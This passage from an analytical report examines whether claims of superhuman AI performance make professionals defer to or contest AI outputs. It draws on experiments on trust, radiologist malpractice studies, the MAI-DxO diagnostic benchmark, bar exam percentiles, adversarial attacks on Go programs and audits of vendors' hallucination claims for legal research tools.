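A superhuman claim could make professionals contest a system less by raising their opinion of it, or by making disagreement riskier or more burdensome. It could also make them contest more, if they doubt that the test covered their work or feel let down by an obvious mistake. The table grades the evidence for each mechanism. "Tested in parts" means that experiments support some of the steps from claim to behaviour, and "conjectured" means that the support comes from interviews, arguments or loosely related experiments. No mechanism has the top grade, "tested directly", which would require the missing experiment described earlier.

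| Mechanism | From claim to behaviour | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing from tests | The system passes tests that experts find hard, so the professional assumes it can do easier work and doesn't check that work | Tested in parts |
| Reinterpreting errors | The professional believes the system is better, so an output that looks wrong seems to reflect something they missed | Conjectured |
| Legal exposure | Jurors expect the system to be right, so the professional is afraid to override it | Tested in parts |
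| Workplace pressure | Managers expect the system to save time, so they leave less time for checking | Conjectured |
| Identity and threat (more contesting) | The claim challenges the professional's expertise, so they look for reasons to disagree | Conjectured |
| Doubts about the test (more contesting) | The professional thinks the test left out part of the job, so they re-examine outputs that depend on it | Tested in parts |
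| Disappointment (more contesting) | The professional expects near perfection, sees an obvious error and stops trusting the system | Tested in parts |

Professionals may also check less simply to save effort, as in Dell'Acqua's model.

### Generalizing from hard tests

A person who can solve hard math problems can usually solve easy ones too. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect the same of AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5, now long out of date, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it was no more likely to solve the problems that people found easy than the ones they found hard.

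Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 participants to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a particular problem, and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimates were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. So they gave a problem's difficulty for humans less weight when predicting ChatGPT's performance, but still a lot when it should have had none. After participants saw the result on a different problem, a success raised their estimates more if people found that problem hard, and a failure lowered them more if people found it easy.

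Claims of superhuman performance usually report successes on tasks that people find hard. A physician who reads that a model solved cases that baffled specialists might assume it can also summarize a patient's notes. That assumption can be wrong. One model in Ahuja's tests handled most financial documents well but usually failed to reconcile accounts.

In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a math problem to an AI or to a person, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard problems right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best choice was to give easy problems to a person and hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds, participants made a final choice for 10 problems of each type. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants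 gave it both types and 55% made the best choice. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box", 15% gave it both types and 73% made the best choice.

The best split of the 20 problems would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI were given all of them and 10.1 if it were given none. Overusing the AI was therefore a much smaller mistake than refusing to use it.

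Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a wider range of questions, from 79 benchmark tasks. Online participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. From 18,972 such responses, Vafa and colleagues built a program to predict people's beliefs, and used it to compare eight language models. Each question added to a model's score as follows:

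- b if the model answered correctly
- α(1 − b) if the model answered incorrectly

Here b is the person's predicted belief that the model will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers, which is higher for someone who needs to be surer before using the model. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for someone who needs to be 50% sure, but lowest for someone who needs to be 99% sure (α = 99). Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

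The difference was very small, though. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 implies that people would give it about a 62% chance of being right on those questions. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392, which implies about 61%. People seem to be overconfident in both models on the questions the models get wrong, and only slightly more so in GPT-4.

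*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) adds that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. A claim about one test is therefore more likely to raise expectations for other tasks. But none of these experiments asked professionals about their own work. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants also chose whether to use the AI before seeing its answer, whereas a physician who already has the answer can still notice an error in it.

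### Errors that look like insight

A professional who thinks a system is superhuman might assume that a strange output reflects something they missed. This is sometimes the right response, since the less accurate side in a disagreement is usually wrong, and Go players have learned to take odd-looking moves by the best programs seriously. But an error can look just as strange as an insight.

Some evidence suggests that people judge the same reasoning more favourably when it comes from a machine. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) reports an experiment in which 84 participants considered expert systems, an early kind of AI, more objective and rational than human advisers who gave identical arguments. The lay participants in Kovach and colleagues' age-guessing experiment also changed their judgments most when an AI contradicted something they had been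 almost sure of. They may have concluded that they had missed something, but people who start near certainty also have more room to change their judgments.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* provides evidence closer to medical practice, from interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany. Some trainees said that fluent, plausible answers could bias them, and three recalled cases in which a language model had nearly swayed them too much. These accounts don't show that trainees would also find wisdom in an implausible answer.

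When people can recognize a strange answer as an error, they seem to take it as a sign of incompetence. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were about equally useless, but only some misunderstood the question in a way that a person might. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy could more easily forgive advice on where to install one than a recommendation for baby food. The less reasonable mistakes reduced trust 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen these mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

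Those parents had read no claim that Dewey outperformed experts, and they could easily see that it had not answered the question. A physician often can't tell whether an unexpected diagnosis is wrong, so a superhuman claim could more easily affect how they interpret it, though no one seems to have tested this.

### Legal exposure

A doctor who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong may have to defend the decision in court. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, on how jurors might react. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 lay people considered hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient (the plaintiff) at these rates:

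| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other case, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that participants sided with the plaintiff 78.7% of the time when the AI had found the cancer, again more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bettelheim adds that fewer participants ruled against the doctor when they knew the AI's error rate.

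Bernstein suspects that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". If so, a superhuman claim could make jurors even harsher towards a doctor who disagreed with the AI, while telling them the AI's actual error rate would make them more lenient. The experiment supports the prediction about error rates but didn't test the one about superhuman claims, because no participants read that the AI outperformed radiologists.

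These results give doctors more reason to accept an AI's warnings than its all-clears. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a warning, a jury could be much more likely to side with the patient. Following a false warning usually leads only to an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to end in court. Bernstein worries that this encourages "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. But a radiologist who suspects a bleed when the AI flags none has little legal reason to defer to it, because participants still sided with the patient half the time when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed.

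Fear of a lawsuit could also encourage doctors to check more. In a follow-up experiment reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who had reached a wrong conclusion. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the scan was reviewed once, compared with 53% when it was reviewed twice. A doctor who knew this might review more scans a second time but still be reluctant to override the AI's warnings.

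Only a small pilot study has tested whether a record of the disagreement changes what radiologists do. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, and analyzed the results from five of the radiologists. In the sessions with AI, the radiologists saw invented AI results, and 12 of these were wrong. The radiologists believed that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file in one session and would not be kept in another.

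| Radiologists' errors when the AI was wrong | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered an unneeded follow-up scan after a false warning | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed a cancer after a false all-clear | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the results on file was associated with significantly more unneeded scans (p = 0.03). The 5.5-point difference is about two of the 40 readings in each session. Most of the increase over working without AI appeared even when radiologists thought no one would keep the results. The difference in missed cancers was about as large, but it came from only 20 readings per session and could be due to chance, so the study can't show whether a record deters doctors more from overriding the AI's warnings than from overriding its all-clears. The radiologists also knew that they were taking part in research and that no one could sue them.

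Interviews suggest that some doctors think about these risks, though not always in ways that favour deferring to the AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians were wary of legal trouble if their psychiatric assessments differed from an AI's recommendations. But one said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

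Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English law does not require doctors to defer to a system just because it is more accurate on average. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. In Berz's view, doctors have a duty to rely on AI only if their institution has endorsed the system and they have enough information to judge its outputs. However, courts may find negligence when a doctor departs from established protocols without explanation. A superhuman claim could therefore gain legal force indirectly if it leads a hospital to write the system into its protocols. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes a similar concern that doctors could become liable for ignoring AI once it is part of the standard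 of care.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has begun to campaign on liability for harm from AI. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Developers can currently leave doctors with much of the responsibility. In an Alabama case about a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

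Such a shield might make doctors contest less, because it would protect a doctor who accepted a wrong output more than one who overrode a correct output. In the second case, the harm would come from the doctor's own decision. The AMA also wants companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. That disclosure could be more helpful to the doctor who overrode the output, since jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate.

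### Workplace pressure

A hospital or law firm that buys a system because it "beats experts" may expect its staff to work faster. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, report that professional firms increasingly require staff to use particular systems, and that slowing a system down to make people think more carefully is unacceptable in efficiency-focused work. Some physicians quoted in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* worry that pressure to be productive will lead to blind trust. One predicted, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore". These are opinions about what might happen, and we know of no study that measures how time targets or managers' expectations affect whether professionals contest a system with a superhuman reputation.

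Employers may also require an explanation for every override. This probably discourages checking less than a shortage of time does. In the earlier contract example, a 10-minute check finds an error in 5 of 100 contracts and saves an average of 20 minutes of later work. If the lawyer had to fill in a 10-minute form for each override, the average time per check would rise only to 10.5 minutes, so checking would still be worthwhile. A target that left no time for the check would prevent all the overrides. The form could have a larger effect on a lawyer who worries about what managers will think of it, but that too is conjecture.

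Whether use is mandatory also affects whom doctors consider responsible. In *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, most physicians interviewed in India and Singapore thought they were liable because they made the final decision, but others thought the hospital should share responsibility if it made the system mandatory. The AMA takes a similar position on mandatory systems. Moving liability to the hospital could make a doctor less afraid to accept a bad output, but it could also give the hospital more reason to find out how often the system is wrong on its own patients.

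Working conditions can also make it harder to escalate a doubtful output. The German trainees said having few colleagues to consult made language models more useful, but also made it riskier to accept the models' suggestions without cross-checking. By contrast, one physician in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* described a workplace where an assistant and a senior physician both review findings. Managers might drop the second review in response to a superhuman claim, though no one in these interviews reported that.

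### Reasons to resist a praised system

Many professionals see making the final decision as part of their job. One German trainee said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer, adding, "I make the decision." A claim that AI outperforms doctors could strengthen this attitude by threatening their standing. Feeling threatened might explain why the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study discounted algorithmic advice, but the researchers did not test this.

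There is better evidence that experts resist a system's advice when they think it lacks part of their knowledge. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* combined two randomized experiments with a field study and interviews about investment decisions. Experts thought AI could use explicit criteria well, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. The AI's advice against an investment significantly influenced their evaluations, since they thought explicit criteria alone could justify a rejection. Its advice to invest had no significant effect on their evaluations, but prompted them to re-examine the investment, focusing on tacit knowledge.

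A superhuman claim based on written cases might not reduce this kind of doubt. A physician could accept that a model beats doctors on those cases and still re-examine any recommendation that depends on how the patient looks or behaves. This would be sensible only if the physician actually has information that the model lacks. The investors did not show the same pattern with human advice, so they may have applied a stricter standard to the AI than to their colleagues.

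High expectations can also lead to disappointment. In Vafa and colleagues' model of people's beliefs, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's opinion about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Because people take failures on easy tasks as especially strong evidence of low ability, a system said to beat specialists could lose a lot of trust by making a mistake that a student would avoid.

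Exaggerated praise did not backfire in the experiments that come closest to testing this, by Yin and colleagues and by Morabito and colleagues. People who had read a flattering description did not end up following the system less or rating it lower than people who had read a modest one. Professionals might react more strongly to an obvious error in their own field. If they then stopped using the system, they could lose its help on the hard cases where it is most useful. Losing that help was the more harmful mistake in Dreyfuss and Raux's math experiment.

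## Do superhuman results hold in everyday practice?

Whether professionals should defer to a praised system depends on how well its test results carry over to ordinary work. In the best-documented medical example, an AI system's lead over physicians shrank when the physicians could use reference materials, and shrank further on more typical cases, but it was still large. A famous result in law looked much less impressive when the system was compared with a different group of people, and Go programs far stronger than any human had a weakness that human players could exploit. There are fewer trials with real patients, and some found gains while others found none.

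### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Most early tests of medical AI gave the model a complete summary of the patient. This is far removed from a doctor's daily work, much of which is finding out what the summary would contain, according to *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024). Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, similarly told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

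King's team therefore built a benchmark in which the physician or AI has to ask for information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals findings only on request, and makes up a plausible result for any test the original doctors didn't order. Another language model grades the final diagnosis, and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

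The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another chooses tests. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The most accurate version diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one American and British physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9%.

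In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the physicians had to work without textbooks and other ordinary resources. Nori and colleagues imposed this restriction because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers, but it meant the physicians worked under worse conditions than they would in a clinic.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how much this mattered. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives scores for physicians with and without references, and for a second set of more typical emergency department cases.

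| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, no references (2025) | 85.5% | 19.9% | 66 |
| Hard cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| Hard cases, textbooks and online references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 |

The restriction on using references inflated the lead, as Carvalho and colleagues said. But access to references closed less than a quarter of the gap on the hard cases, so the restriction does not explain most of that gap.

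MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians was smaller again on the emergency cases, mainly because the physicians did better. MAI-DxO scored slightly lower on these than on cases that a medical journal had selected for their difficulty. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that problems that are easy for people are not necessarily easy for an AI. MAI-DxO got one in five of the emergency cases wrong, though a physician who reads that it solves the hardest cases in medicine might expect it to be nearly perfect on ordinary ones.

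If we again assume independent errors, the earlier formula implies that a physician who disagrees with the system would be right about 4% of the time on the 2025 figures, 10% on the hard cases with references, and 18% on the emergency cases. An extra test that would waste money at 4% could easily be worth ordering at 18%. The physician would still be wrong in most of these disagreements, so the more realistic figures support checking more often but not routinely overriding the system.

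### What the headline combined

In Microsoft's first announcement of the system, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that it diagnosed up to 85% of the cases correctly, more than four times the physicians' rate, and that it reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than the physicians did. Both claims are defensible, but no single version of MAI-DxO achieved both results. The version that scored 85.5% ordered tests worth an average of $7,184 per patient, more than twice the physicians' $2,963. A cheaper version cost $2,396 and scored 79.9%. A hospital that chose the cheaper version would still get far better results than these physicians achieved, but with an error rate of about 20% instead of 14.5%.

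The test was fairer in some other respects. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's headline score covered all 304. This put the AI at a disadvantage, because it did better on the recent cases. Most of those cases also appeared after the language models' training data ended, so the system could not have learned their answers from it.

The grader is a more obvious worry, because the same OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers and powered the version of MAI-DxO behind the headline result. It might have scored diagnoses higher when they were worded like its own. To check, physicians at Microsoft regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the grader on five, and in four of those they thought the grade was too strict. Lenient grading therefore can't account for much of the lead.

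The choice of physicians matters more. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. In practice, they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital's generalists and specialists. The 2026 study again compared the system with individual physicians, so it did not answer this question.

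The best of the 21 physicians got 41% right, about twice the average. They had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged some to hurry. None of this would bring a generalist close to 80%, but an oncologist who disagrees with MAI-DxO about a tumour can't use these results to tell who is more likely to be right.

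### A test without healthy patients

Every patient in the journal cases was seriously ill. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people, and that they do not know whether its lead extends to common conditions.

Suppose 1,000 people see a family doctor about tiredness. Ten have a rare disease, and an AI system correctly identifies eight of them. If it also flags 2% of the others, it raises about 20 false alarms, and 29% of its alarms are right. If it flags 20% of the others, it raises 198 false alarms, and only 4% of its alarms are right. On a benchmark made up only of the ten sick patients, it would score 80% in both cases.

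So two systems could get the same score even if one's warnings justify an immediate test and the other's are nearly always wrong. The journal cases are a reasonable guide when a patient has baffled several doctors, and a generalist then has good reason to take MAI-DxO's suggestion seriously even if it seems odd. But before acting on a warning about a patient who is probably just short of sleep, the doctor should know how often the system raises false alarms, because the journal cases are a poor guide to such patients.

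Microsoft, which announced the 2026 results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*, plans a study in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with MAI-DxO and that researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The study should show how accurate the system is on patients who weren't selected for journal publication, but not whether physicians catch its errors, because they will assess the patients without it.

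### The same results in more modest words

Brodeur and colleagues published the o1-preview study, which provided the emergency cases at the start, first as a preprint and then in *Science*. The two versions differ more in wording than in figures. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the model "displayed superhuman diagnostic and reasoning abilities" in all the experiments. In *Science*, they wrote that it "outperformed physician baselines". They also replaced the preprint's claim that language models had reached superhuman performance in general medical reasoning with a claim about tests, which were what they had measured, writing that the models had "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning".

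The results hardly changed, although the word "superhuman" disappeared. The number of emergency cases fell from 79 to 76, and the model's lead over the better physician at triage rose from 11.4 to 11.8 percentage points. Its score on the patient-management cases rose from 86% to 89%.

The published version also describes more of the study's limitations. It says that the model and the physicians worked only from text, whereas doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. Clinicians had also tidied up many of the test cases in advance, which, according to the paper, may make AI look better than it would on messy records. The paper also reports that the newer model did not clearly improve on older ones at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

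The emergency experiment used records as the hospital had written them, and the model still led, which partly answers the point about tidy cases. Of the two physicians who graded the answers, one could not say whether the AI had produced the list for 83.6% of the lists, and the other for 94.4%, so favouritism towards either side is unlikely to explain the result.

Brodeur and colleagues had already partly answered Gustavo Carneiro's objection by calling for trials with patients in both versions of their paper. Wei Xing asked which patients the model fails. Brodeur and colleagues accept that performance may vary with the diagnosis, the patient and the hospital, but they have no figures on this, so a doctor would have to find out locally.

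One of the model's largest leads over physicians in the study is weak evidence about which of them to believe. Physicians graded written answers to 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, on a ten-point scale for how well the reasoning was documented. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. A language model can easily write out every step, while an experienced doctor may reason just as well and write down less. When a physician disagrees with the model about a patient, this result should count for much less than the model's lead at triage.

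A system can also be good at one stage of a diagnosis and bad at another. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 29 standard cases to 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses along the way. Medical students graded the answers against a reference manual, so a sensible list could lose marks for differing from the manual's.

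A doctor who wants to contest a diagnosis needs to know what else it could be. If the result holds up, a system whose final diagnosis is usually right may still be little help with that. Listing the alternatives before looking at the system's answer would make up for this weakness.

### The bar exam

In 2023, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the claim still shows how much a percentile depends on the other test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the figure seemed to come from a February sitting, when an unusually large share of candidates have already failed the exam. GPT-4 ranked much lower against first-time candidates, and lower still against people who had passed, especially on the essays.

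If 1,000 people take a bar exam and 600 fail, a passing score that beats 900 of the 1,000 is at the 90th percentile. But it beats only 300 of the 400 who passed, so it is at the 75th percentile among people who can become lawyers. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, and they were good enough to pass.

Even the lower percentile compares the model with new lawyers taking an exam. A tax partner with 20 years' experience who disagrees with the model about a tax question can learn almost nothing from either percentile, because neither compares the model with tax lawyers or measures its performance on tax questions.

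More recent tests have used lawyers' actual tasks. The *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025), by the testing company Vals AI, compared several commercial products with practising lawyers on seven kinds of work. The best products outscored the lawyers at answering questions about documents and summarizing them, but the lawyers were better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract). These products have probably improved since then. For a lawyer deciding what to check, separate scores for each task are still more useful than one overall ranking, as they were in Ahuja's tests on financial documents.

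### Go programs with a blind spot

The best programs for the board game Go are clearly superhuman. Winning doesn't depend on human judgment, the programs have played professionals under fair conditions, and they are far stronger. Go is therefore a good test of whether a system can be much better than people overall and still fail badly in particular situations.

Superhuman results do not always hold. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won nearly all its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a group of the opposing program's stones, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Skilled human players learned the trick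 and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against the attack: training KataGo on positions from it, training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and building a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same attack.

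Go players still have little reason to override KataGo in ordinary games. The positions that make KataGo lose almost never come up unless someone sets out to create them, and its odd-looking moves are otherwise much more likely to be right than a player's objection. A player who knows about the trick and sees a ring forming has good reason to disagree with the program about the ring, but not about the rest of the game.

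Most patients aren't trying to fool a diagnostic system, so in that respect medicine is closer to an ordinary game. But a lawyer who uses AI to review the other side's contract, or an auditor who uses it to look for fraud, faces people who could learn what the system misses and write their documents accordingly. In that work, a high average score on ordinary documents is less reassuring, and it makes sense to check a sample of the documents the system has cleared. This is an inference from Go, but people committing fraud have a much stronger incentive to look for such weaknesses than people playing a board game.

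### Trials in routine care

The most direct way to find out whether a test result holds in practice is a randomized trial that gives the system to some professionals or patients and compares their results with those of the rest. One of the clearest gains comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which Lång and colleagues first reported in 2023, an AI system scored the mammograms of half the women, and most of those with low scores went to only one radiologist. Screening detected at least as many cancers in this group as in the other, with far less reading and no marked increase in false alarms.

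Screening may be an unusually favourable case because the work closely resembles the test. Both involve the same kind of image and the same question for the radiologist. The trial also used the AI's scores to decide where a second reader would be most useful, rather than having radiologists defer to the AI in general.

Work in a general clinic is much less predictable. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied a language model system at clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. The system, which Penda built with an OpenAI model, read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed the records found that clinicians with the system made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment than those without it. Patients' reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between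 the two groups.

At first, the clinicians in Nairobi left many of the system's most serious warnings unresolved. They left fewer unresolved after Penda's managers encouraged them to use the system and showed them how. Much of the early problem in this setting was therefore that clinicians did not act on good advice, and a system's benchmark accuracy could not have predicted how often that would happen.

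Colonoscopy shows how a gain in one setting can disappear in another. Software that marks possible polyps on the screen helped doctors find more of them in many trials, often at specialist centres. But the software made no significant difference in a randomized trial that Wei and colleagues ran at community clinics in the United States (*Evaluation of Computer-Aided Detection During Colonoscopy in the Community*, 2023). One possible reason, unrelated to whether doctors trusted the software, is that it can only mark a polyp the doctor has already brought into view. A doctor who withdraws the camera too quickly will miss the same polyps with or without it.

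## What happens when vendors overstate performance?

Professionals often hear about a system's performance from the company selling it. Independent tests of legal research tools have found many more errors than the advertising suggested, and American regulators have acted against a few vendors that could not back up their claims. But an accurate figure can also lead a doctor or lawyer to overrate a product, and regulators find that much harder to prevent.

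### Four kinds of overstatement

The most obvious kind of overstatement is a false figure. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is something false that an AI makes up.) The Texas attorney general's office alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces stands by its figure. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes per summary.

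A figure can also be true but come from a test that is easier than the job. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on a set of legal tasks called BigLaw Bench, but Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026) reports that it got perfect scores on only 43% of them. A lawyer would have found something to fix in the other 57%. Harvey (2026), which sells AI to law firms, reported that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench but 2.5% on LAB, a benchmark that gives credit only when the work passes on every point. The tasks differ, but strict scoring alone could produce such a gap. If a task had 49 requirements and a model met each one 92.7% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 49 only about 2.4% of the time. Harvey did not overstate anything, since it published both scores, but a partner who heard only the higher one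 might expect to sign most of the model's work without reading it.

Other true figures rest on a weak human baseline, as when Microsoft first compared MAI-DxO with doctors who could not look anything up. A milder example comes from the legal research company Alexi, which announced through Business Wire that its product was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for lawyers. Both figures come from Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 study in which lawyers from one US firm had two weeks to answer 200 research questions using any tool except generative AI. That is a fair test of lawyers working without AI, but ChatGPT was also 80% accurate. The lawyers' 71% is therefore the wrong comparison for legal professionals who already use general-purpose AI tools at work, as most did in a survey cited by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

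Vendors can also describe a narrow result as a general ability. LexisNexis advertised in 2024 that its Lexis+ AI delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case in which another judge had written the opinion.

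### Testing the "hallucination-free" tools

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research tools between March and May 2024. Each tool searched a database of legal documents, then had a language model write an answer based on what the search found. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or the source it cited did not support it. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), gives these results.

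| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI (a Thomson Reuters product, like Westlaw) appears to hallucinate about as often as Lexis+ AI only because it left most questions without a usable answer. About half of its direct answers contained a hallucination. Some questions deliberately included false premises, but these don't explain the errors, because the tools did best on them.

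Part of the gap between the advertising and the results comes from how hallucination is defined. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases and laws, which would give a much lower rate. But a real case that does not support the argument is harder for a lawyer to catch than an invented one, because the lawyer has to read it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for judging legal AI on whether the cited authority supports each claim. Assuring lawyers that the citations are real could discourage the reading that would reveal citations that don't support the argument. In the earlier contract example, checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 5%, so a lawyer who knew the rate was 17% or 33% would check, but one who believed it was "nearly zero" would reasonably skip the check.

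These versions are now old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about applying the results to current products. Both companies also sell surveys of the law in all 50 states, which LexisNexis says once took weeks and now take minutes. A newer study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested the two tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%.

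The two tools made opposite kinds of mistakes, which their overall accuracy figures don't show. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions it should have found, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29%, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. A lawyer should therefore be most suspicious when Westlaw AI reports that a state has a rule and when Lexis+ AI reports that it has none.

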